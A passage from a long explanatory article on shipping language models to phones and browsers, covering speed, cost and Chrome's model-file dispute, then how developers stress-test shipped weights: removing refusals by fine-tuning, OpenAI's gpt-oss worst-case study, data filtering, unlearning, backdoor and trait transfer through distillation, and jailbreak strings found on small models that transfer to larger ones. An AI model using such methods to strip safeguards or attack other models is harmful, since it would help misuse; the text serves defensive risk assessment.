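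Local running does better on short exchanges. For a 100-token prompt and a 10-token reply, such as a typing suggestion, E2B on the phone's graphics chip would need about 0.2 seconds and the hosted Gemma 3n about 0.6. The phone is faster only if the model is already in memory, because reading a 2.58 GB file from flash first would add half a second.

Servers have the advantage on long prompts. The Android Developers Blog gives a prefill speed of 940 tokens a second for Gemini Nano on a Pixel 10 Pro, so a user would wait 17 seconds for the first word of a summary of a 16,000-token document. Agents reach such lengths quickly because they keep adding tool results and earlier steps to their prompts. Alderson reports that at that length, even a 304-watt desktop graphics card running an 8-billion-parameter model drops from 100 tokens a second to under 10, counting prefill, while cloud speeds barely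 change.

### Working without a connection

An app can call a local model as often as it needs to without adding to a server bill. The model also works on a plane, in a basement or during a network failure, which is probably the advantage a server is least able to match. The user's connection fails more often than the server, which is rarely the weak point. The listing for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, shows 99.9% uptime.

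A local model can also be unavailable. A browser or phone must first download it, which takes a good connection and several gigabytes of free space. Chrome can also delete Gemini Nano mid-session if the disk fills up, and Google warns developers that the browser will not download it again until a website or feature requests it. A user who is offline then has no model. An app meant to work offline therefore has to check that the model is present before the user disconnects, or ship its own copy.

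### What the developer saves

The saving on servers depends on the number of tokens. Suppose that 100 million devices make 20 requests a day and that each request involves 500 tokens, counting prompt and answer:

100 million × 20 × 500 × 365 = 365 trillion tokens a year

Serving 365 trillion tokens a year at $0.10 per million would cost $36.5 million. Hosted models of similar size now cost less. AnotherWrapper's *Gemma 4 E2B Pricing* (2026) lists $0.02 per million input tokens and $0.04 per million output tokens at the end of August 2026. If each request has 400 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the average price is $0.024 per million and the yearly bill falls to $8.8 million.

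| Hosted model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Yearly cost | Per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.02 / $0.04 | $8.8 million | $0.09 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | $0.06 / $0.12 | $26.3 million | $0.26 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | $0.06 / $0.33 | $41.6 million | $0.42 |

E2B is the closest match for Nano 4 Fast, and Gemma 3n is the closest match for the previous version, which shares its architecture. At these prices, moving light text work off the servers saves 9 to 26 cents per device a year, which is a small reason to accept the risks of shipping weights.

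These are retail prices, and a company that runs its own data centres might pay less. Prices also vary widely between sellers. DeepInfra, which sells such hosting, found in *Gemma 4 Pricing, Benchmarks & Real-World Cost Analysis* (2026) that average prices for the same 26-billion-parameter model ranged from $0.10 to $0.70 per million tokens. At $0.70, the yearly bill would be $256 million.

The cloud bill depends more on usage than on price. The example allows each device 10,000 tokens a day, but a feature that summarises every notification or checks every web page for scams could use a hundred times as many, which would raise the cheapest bill to $876 million. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) therefore recommends local models for frequent tasks such as proofreading. A small app developer may also care more about avoiding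 a bill that grows with every new user than about the total.

Distribution costs offset part of the saving. Sending a 4 GB model to 100 million devices transfers 400 million gigabytes, which costs $4 million at an assumed cent per gigabyte. Chrome downloads the whole model again for each update, so the first download and one update would cost $8 million, compared with the $8.8 million saved in the cheapest case. A company with its own delivery network would pay less, but a developer who updates the model every month could easily spend more on downloads than on servers.

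### What users pay instead

Light use takes little energy. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a 3-billion-parameter model on a Xiaomi 17's graphics chip used about 0.02 joules per input token and 0.18 per output token. The 10,000 daily tokens in the example would use about 540 joules a day, which is less than 1% of a typical phone battery and adds up to about a cent's worth of household electricity over a year. These figures cover only the chip's energy, measured with the screen off. In continuous use, with the screen on and a much larger model running from flash, Shams's iPhone drained an estimated 26.5% of its battery per hour, though that estimate comes from one recording of under five minutes.

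A running model can also slow down other apps on the phone, because they need the same memory bandwidth. *Inference in the Shadows* (Xin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that running a language model in the background raised the share of visibly stuttering frames in foreground apps by 153%. The model itself lost less than 2% of its speed.

Memory may be the largest cost. Counterpoint Research describes an ongoing memory crisis in the industry and presents Apple's use of flash as a way to need less working memory. According to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, E2B can run in under 1.5 GB on some devices. Adding 1.5 GB to each of 100 million phones would cost $750 million at an assumed $5 per gigabyte, about 85 times the yearly server bill in the cheapest case. Most phones would have some of this memory anyway, and other apps can use it when the model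 is idle. But if a company adds memory mainly to run a local model and passes the cost on, its customers will pay far more than the servers would have cost.

### Supporting many kinds of device

Developers choose the hardware for a server-side model, but a shipped model has to run on whatever people own, and the same file can run at very different speeds on different phones. Cai and colleagues ran the same 1-billion-parameter model with the same program, MNN, on two phones with the same Qualcomm chip. One phone generated 62 tokens a second and the other 3. Software made a large difference even on a single phone, where one program processed prompts more than ten times as fast as another. Beebom's *I Tested On-Device AI on Android and iPhone*, which compared four recent flagship phones, also attributed the gaps it found more to software than to hardware.

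Google deals with this variety by shipping more than one model. Chrome runs a short graphics test to decide whether to download a version of Gemini Nano with about 4 billion parameters, a smaller one with about 2 billion, or neither. Computers without a suitable graphics chip can run the model on the main processor if they meet other requirements. There are further versions for phones. By April 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026), the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 had the third generation of Gemini Nano, while developers were testing two versions of the fourth.

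Each version needs its own testing, and often its own adapters. Google trains adapters for individual features so that output such as a summary meets the same standard on every version of Nano. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so each new base model in Chrome requires new adapters. A team supporting five features that need adapters on three base models would have to train and check 15 adapters.

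A fix to a server-side model can reach every user at once, but a fix to a shipped model takes days or weeks to arrive and misses devices that stay switched off or have no room for the download. Chrome, for example, looks for a new model only when the browser starts. A website's code also cannot find out which version a visitor has, so a developer who gets a complaint about a bad answer may have trouble reproducing it.

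### The dispute over Chrome's model file

In May 2026, users began complaining about weights.bin, Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano. Some suspected a virus or spyware, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Google's documentation shows that a website can trigger the download without the user asking for it, by calling one of Chrome's AI functions. In a new browser profile with scam detection switched on, a site can trigger it just by checking whether the model is available.

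Google replied that the model powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud", and that it is automatically removed when a computer runs low on resources. Google also said that in February it began rolling out a setting that deletes the model and stops further downloads.

Many users didn't have that setting. Two days later, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) described a workaround that involved turning off two experimental options, restarting the browser and deleting the folder by hand. Chrome could download the file again if the options stayed on, and a later update might undo the workaround anyway.

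Google made reasonable points about privacy and automatic removal, but it did not address the complaint that Chrome had taken up several gigabytes without permission. A developer could avoid most such complaints by stating the model's size and purpose before the download and letting everyone turn it off from the first day. Some people would then decline the model, and the developer would have to run the feature on a server for them or not offer it to them.

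## Testing a device model as if its safeguards will be removed

A developer who finds local running worthwhile still needs to know what someone could do with an extracted copy of the model. The way to find out is to attack the model before shipping it, in five steps:

1. List the safeguards that the device's owner could switch off.
2. Measure the model's dangerous abilities without them.
3. Have a well-resourced team fine-tune the model for harm, then measure again.
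4. Compare the results with the best open-weight models of the day.
5. Decide whether to ship the model, change it or keep it on a server.

Developers have often assessed the model as released, although a determined attacker would use an altered one. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the reports on recent open-weight releases, such as Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm by how readily the model refused unsafe requests.

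### Taking the safeguards away

| Safeguard | How it works | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Separate software blocks certain words or topics | Runs the model without it |
| Guardrail model | A second, smaller model judges each request or answer | Runs the model without it |
| System prompt | The app places hidden instructions before the user's request | Deletes or rewrites it |
| Trained refusals | The model has learned to decline some requests | Trains the model to comply |
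| Missing knowledge | The developer kept certain material out of training | Tries to teach it back |

The first three safeguards are worth testing separately, even though anyone with the weights can leave them out, because most people will only use the model as shipped. Trained refusals need further testing if outside app developers can train adapters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

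Testers can underestimate a model's abilities if it refuses to answer. Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's biology tests, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts score about 20% on it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored higher than the experts.

Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with little damage to the rest of the model. They gave it extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With mild tuning, the method preserved performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

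The tester should also give the model tools that the product lacks. A phone's writing assistant may have no web access, but anyone who has the weights can connect the model to a search engine. In OpenAI's study, most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out the second, third and fourth steps with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then took that attacker's role, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for successful answers.

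For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology datasets. They also gave it extra practice at its weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

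They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's server-side models. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
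|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | Level with all three, within noise |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
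| Professional capture-the-flag | Worse | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

Cyber training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model ignored the browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching source code on a private machine might accept that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide on somebody else's live system.

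SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the four outside biology tests with OpenAI, and the evaluation group METR gave feedback. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group formally reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and it released the model.

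The study's team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated how much more gpt-oss offered. It may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because the training sets were small, the surrounding software was simple, and the team did not try teaching the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The biology result left little room for error, since the fine-tuned model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

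### How the result has aged

The open-weight models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss are no longer the best available. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, later compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to one of those models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws (50.5 to 42.2), but lower on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges (40.0 to 49.5).

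Kimi K3, from the next generation of open-weight models, gave clearer evidence of attack capability. In 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had it attack a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. OpenAI used different simulated networks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but neither gpt-oss nor o3 had completed one without hints. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* adds that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on its hardest scenario test, CyScenarioBench, and that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks much more reliably than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before.

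OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk is better supported now than in 2025, because attackers can download better models. Its finding that cyber fine-tuning hardly helps is less likely to hold for newer models. The 2025 model failed because it lacked general skill at long tasks, and newer models have much more of it. A developer testing a new model therefore has to repeat the fine-tuning.

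The model in the study was also far too large for a phone, since its 120 billion parameters take up 60 GB at 4 bits per weight. The same procedure works for a phone model, but the most plausible attacker is different. Someone with millions of dollars to spend on fine-tuning would get more from a large open-weight model than from a small one taken off a phone. For a phone model, cheap attacks by people with one good computer therefore deserve at least as much attention as expensive ones.

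### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

The fourth step measures marginal risk, which for a shipped model is a difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model ships − expected harm if it does not

NTIA used this measure in its 2024 report and advised the US government to monitor open models rather than restrict them at that time. The measure keeps a developer from counting information available in any library as a risk of the model. But the result depends on which alternative the developer compares the model with.

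A device model needs to be compared with both the best open-weight model of any size and the best one that runs on similar hardware. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up about 1.5 TB, so few people can run it without renting a data centre's machines. The second comparison matters because an attacker may want to work offline and leave no record with a hosting company. A phone model could be far less capable than Kimi K3 and still be the most dangerous model that runs on a laptop.

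The usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose each developer may release a model that scores up to 4 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability, which is about the lead gpt-oss had over DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. If the best open model scores 40 and serious danger starts at 60, five releases can reach that level, and each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and conclude that developers should also consider absolute risk.

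An absolute limit stops small increases in risk from adding up only if every developer follows it. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The careful developer then gives up a product, and the public still gets access to a more dangerous model. This is a reason to want shared limits, but developers shouldn't ignore the limit because they expect a rival to exceed it, since the rival may not. Two checks work better together than either alone: the fine-tuned model should stay below a fixed level of danger (safety frameworks define such levels formally), and it should add little to what people can already download.

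### How far free models trail the frontier

The speed at which open-weight models improve determines how long a shipped model will differ from the free ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the gap by the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the date when a public closed model first reached it. The only figure for phones is a rough one from Tunguz, an investor, who compared Gemma 4 E4B with GPT-4o on one coding benchmark.

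| Model compared with the closed frontier | Lag | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models, task length (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Best open-weight model, cyber ability (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the overall open-weight leader (Raschka) | 93 days | December 2026 |
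| Amazon Ergo, the US open-weight leader (Raschka) | 177 days | December 2026 |
| Best models for a single gaming graphics card (Epoch AI) | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, on a phone (Tunguz) | 23 months | April 2026 |

Part of the spread comes from measuring the lag on different dates, because it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Raschka also compares only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

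The gap is shrinking. The Decoder reports that AISI put it at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But a developer worried about hacking should plan with the cyber figure, which is longer than the general one, because free models may take half a year or more to catch up in hacking even if they catch up sooner in everything else.

The figures for small hardware are less reliable. Epoch AI's data for gaming cards end in August 2025, and small models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be longer. A coding test that a 2024 model could already do well is weak evidence about dangerous abilities. Still, if phone models are about two years behind the frontier and the best open models are about four months behind it, an ordinary phone model is more than a year and a half behind models anyone can download. It will usually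 pass the comparison with open models of any size. The exceptions to look for are models with special training in a risky subject and models that clearly beat others of their size.

A model that passes both checks can ship even if the developer expects its weights to be extracted. A model that fails the fixed limit should stay on a server or be retrained, however good its filters are. The decision is harder when a model fails only after costly fine-tuning. The developer should then ask whether an attacker could get a more dangerous model by spending the same money on an open-weight one. If so, extraction adds little risk, and keeping the model off phones protects almost nobody.

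### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer may still be able to fix a model that fails by training it again. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, whereas filtering the training data keeps it from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effect of filtering lasts. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is not much larger than models that run on phones.

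Their filter had two stages. The first searched for terms from a list that another model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist papers, and passed every document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents therefore needed only a simple text search. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the rest were really about the dangerous subject. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase.

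The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects other than biology. On the hardest version of the biothreat questions, where the model can't compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with the strongest available protections added after training. Previous work had undone such protections within a few hundred steps.

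The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. The added protections quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out. This matters for any developer who invites outsiders to train adapters.

An attacker can test resistance on this scale cheaply. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, or roughly $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. The training text could cost far more. The dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to produce, and that material was only a fairly harmless stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues think good data, more than computing power, may become the attacker's main obstacle, but they did not measure how hard it would be to assemble.

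Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that the user supplies. When the question came with a research abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. A method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. Someone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little in that case.

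The experiments also used multiple-choice questions to test factual knowledge in models that were weak for their size, so they don't show that filtering would remove practical laboratory skill from a stronger model. Filtering also doesn't seem to work for general behaviour such as writing abusive text, which a model can do without rare facts. And a small model trained on a larger one's outputs may learn the filtered material from them.

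Filtering gave less encouraging results for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to fall behind o4-mini, which had no such cut, but the two did about equally well on biology once they removed both models' refusals. Halving the datasets probably left enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on the subject. The two teams also used different tests, so the amount removed may not fully explain the difference.

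Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
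| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. This is probably because exploiting software takes the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot was also making the model better at programming. A coding assistant has to learn programming, so its developer can't leave that out the way the developer of a writing assistant can leave out books on a particular virus.

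Moonshot did well by the comparison in step four, since its released model scores below a rival's open-weight one. The result is less reassuring when judged against an absolute limit. The scores also describe the model as released, and only a fine-tuning attack like OpenAI's would show how quickly someone could restore the missing 9.5 points.

### What an update can repair

An update can replace a broken filter, train the model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak, or swap in a base model with cleaner training data. These fixes reach nearly every user, but they don't change extracted copies of the model. People who hold those copies can get more out of them over time, because fine-tuning methods and the tools around models keep improving. Passing the third step therefore shows only that the model withstood the methods testers had at the time.

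An update can also increase the risk, because extractors can then take a more capable model. Each new base model therefore needs the whole test again. If the new version fails, the developer can keep the old one. Once a dangerous version has shipped, replacing it with a weaker one mostly takes the dangerous capability away from people who were not misusing it.

The remaining repairs are made outside the model. If a leaked model can find flaws in a particular program, fixing the program protects people even though the model is still in circulation, but only if users get the fix in time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before Mozilla delivered the fixes to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A developer whose own test reveals an ability like this should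 warn the makers of the affected software and hold the model back until the fixes are on users' machines.

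## Whether a small distilled model exposes the larger model behind it

Many device models learned part of what they can do from a much larger model that stays on a server. Testing the small model shows what someone could do with an extracted copy of it. A developer may also worry that the copy gives something away about the large model, which could be far more valuable or more dangerous. That worry covers four questions:

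1. Could someone work out the large model's weights from the small one?
2. How much of the large model's ability does the small one carry?
3. Does it carry text that the large model memorised, or hidden traits?
4. Does having it make the large model easier to attack?

### How a small model learns from a large one

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

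p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose that a teacher has to complete "The capital of Australia is" and considers three cities:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
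| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training text shows only that the next word was "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more likely wrong answer than Melbourne, and the higher temperature makes this difference easier for the student to learn.

During training, both models read the same text and the student's weights change a little at a time to reduce a matching loss:

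loss = −τ² Σ_i p_i log q_i

The p_i are the teacher's softened probabilities and the q_i are the student's. Without the factor τ², which keeps the size of the weight changes steady when the temperature changes, the loss at τ = 2 is 1.10 for a student that gives each city one third and 0.83 for a student that matches the teacher exactly. The loss can't reach zero because the teacher's own probabilities are split among the cities. Softening is optional for language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, got the best students at τ = 1, which means no softening.

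Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's logits, and it is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. A developer without that access can instead fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's written answers, which any customer who can send the teacher questions can collect. For mathematics and programming, these answers often include reasoning traces, so the student is trained on the teacher's written intermediate steps as well as its results.

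In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token, so the student gets corrections on the kind of text it produces.

### Why the teacher's weights stay secret

A student model small enough for a phone is far too small to contain its teacher. A 3-billion-parameter student at 2 bits per weight takes up 0.75 GB, while a trillion-parameter teacher at 8 bits per weight takes up 1 TB, about 1,300 times as much. Someone with only the student's file would have to get more than 99.9% of the teacher's file from somewhere else. Even compressed to 2 bits per weight, the teacher would take up 250 GB.

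Even a student as large as its teacher wouldn't reveal the teacher's weights. Distillation trains the student on the teacher's outputs, and many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer and moving their connections to match changes the file but not the model's answers.

The exception is a small model made by cutting down a larger model's weight matrices and training what was left. It contains parts of the larger model's weights, though the training will have altered them. Developers should therefore check whether the student started from the teacher's weights or its own.

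### How much ability a student can carry

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. In simplified form, their results fit this formula:

student's loss = teacher's loss + k × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments, and k depends on how the teacher compares with what the student could have learned without it. More training data shrinks the D term but not the N term, so a small student will still perform worse than a much stronger teacher however long it trains.

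A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past a certain point, the teacher becomes too hard for the student to imitate, and the student's loss rises. This is known as the capacity gap. When a company improves its server model, neither the company nor an attacker can assume that the next device model will be better as a result.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training matches distillation once the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation is mainly a way to make a good small model with less of both when a teacher already exists. However, the study measured average error on English web text, and a large gain in one skill can leave that average almost unchanged.

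DeepSeek gave the best-known example of such a gain in January 2025. It had R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, help produce about 800,000 training examples, some 600,000 of them involving reasoning, and fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them. These are DeepSeek's scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, for R1 and four of the six:

| Model | Score | Share of R1's score |
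|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 100% |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 91% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 87% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 70% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 36% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and it scored only 47.0%. The examples evidently passed on a great deal of R1's ability. But the two smallest students started from models that already specialised in mathematics, so R1 does not account for their whole scores.

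A frontier teacher doesn't guarantee a strong student, even in mathematics. Apple refined its larger device model with outputs from Google's Gemini models, but the model finished last of four in a mathematics test by the writer Julien Simon. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026), Simon also notes that Apple's developer guide advises against using the device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning. Apple designed it for other work, such as summaries and dictation.

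A student model may learn most of a narrow skill from many of the teacher's worked examples, but it won't learn everything the teacher can do. The developer chooses the examples and can leave out those on dangerous subjects that the product doesn't need.

### Using distillation to leave abilities behind

Distillation can also help remove an ability. Unlearning methods train a finished model to behave as if it lacked certain knowledge, but a little fine-tuning usually brings the knowledge back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. The imitating model's behaviour changed as intended, but fine-tuning quickly restored the ability because the ability had remained in the weights.

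They then trained a new student, with random starting weights, on the outputs of a model that had gone through unlearning. The student copied the visible behaviour but mostly didn't acquire the hidden ability, so it resisted fine-tuning much better. Another version uses less computing power. It adds random noise to a copy of the unlearned model, then distils the unlearned model into that noisy copy. More noise requires more training but makes the removal more robust. At the strongest setting, the result was about as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% of the computing power.

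Unlearning an ability in the teacher before distilling is attractive for device models because many developers distil them anyway. It gives the student less of the ability to inherit, whereas unlearning after distillation may leave the ability in the shipped weights. The clearest results come from artificial language and arithmetic tasks, so a developer still needs to test whether fine-tuning the finished student brings the ability back.

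### Memorised text

Large models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that average memorisation rates may look low, but models memorise rare or oddly formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, disproportionately often. Such text is also easier to extract from larger models.

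A private passage that was only in the teacher's training data can reach the student only through the teacher's outputs. If the student trains on the teacher's written answers, the developer can search them for long exact matches with the teacher's private data and delete those matches. This check is weaker when the student is trained to match the teacher's next-word probabilities, because even if a document contains just the start of a private passage, the teacher's probabilities would still favour the memorised next word. The most direct test is to give the finished student the openings of known private documents and see whether it reproduces the rest.

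### Hidden traits

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they made a teacher favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to favour owls. Later work, summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), extended the finding to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

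Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, and their theory assumes that both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives an intuitive reason for this condition. A preference for owls shifts the teacher's numbers in an essentially arbitrary way that depends on its internal structure. Those numbers can pass the preference to the student only if the student's structure is similar, which usually means that it started from the same weights.

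Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect does not strictly require the student and teacher to have the same starting weights. If it did, most device models would be safe from it, because a 3-billion-parameter student can't have the same starting weights as a trillion-parameter teacher. The researchers fine-tuned thousands of small models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference.

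| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

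The last two rows cover transfers between different sizes of Pythia, a family of research models, and between Pythia and another family, OLMo. The other rows cover only Pythia models. The gain is the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Transfer through numbers therefore still happens without a shared starting point, but it is much weaker. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

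On-policy distillation is more worrying. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities, the teacher's preference for an animal passed to a different model in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the text never mentioned the animal. In the more detailed tests, models with the same origin had no consistent advantage. Part of the explanation is that the teacher gave animal words a higher probability even where nobody would write them. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the matching loss, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from the smaller of two Pythia models to the larger almost vanished. Screening the training text is therefore not enough if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities.

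These experiments mostly test preferences for favourite animals in small models, and traits that matter for safety may transfer differently. Transfer also depended on model size, but not in a simple way. The smallest Pythia model tested passed its preference to all the larger ones up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from them.

For a developer, the main danger is that the student inherits something unwanted, especially if another company made the teacher. For the teacher's owner, the danger is that someone with the student's weights might use them to learn about the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a method that identifies a hidden trait from the changes fine-tuning made to the student, without the training data. It requires comparing the student with its original base model, which a phone may not contain. The identification may also be approximate,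 since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students pick up related traits, such as a liking for a similar colour.

### Rehearsing attacks on the student

A person with the student's weights can develop attacks on it in private and then try them on the teacher. Zhao and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a copy of a language model had weaknesses similar to the original's against adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model fail.

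Better-known evidence came in 2023, when Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of odd-looking text that make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The search uses the weights to calculate which changes to the string will help most, so nobody can run it directly on a server-side model. They ran it on small open-weight models, chiefly Vicuna, whose makers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT. The strings worked in roughly 88% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but in only 2% on Claude 2.

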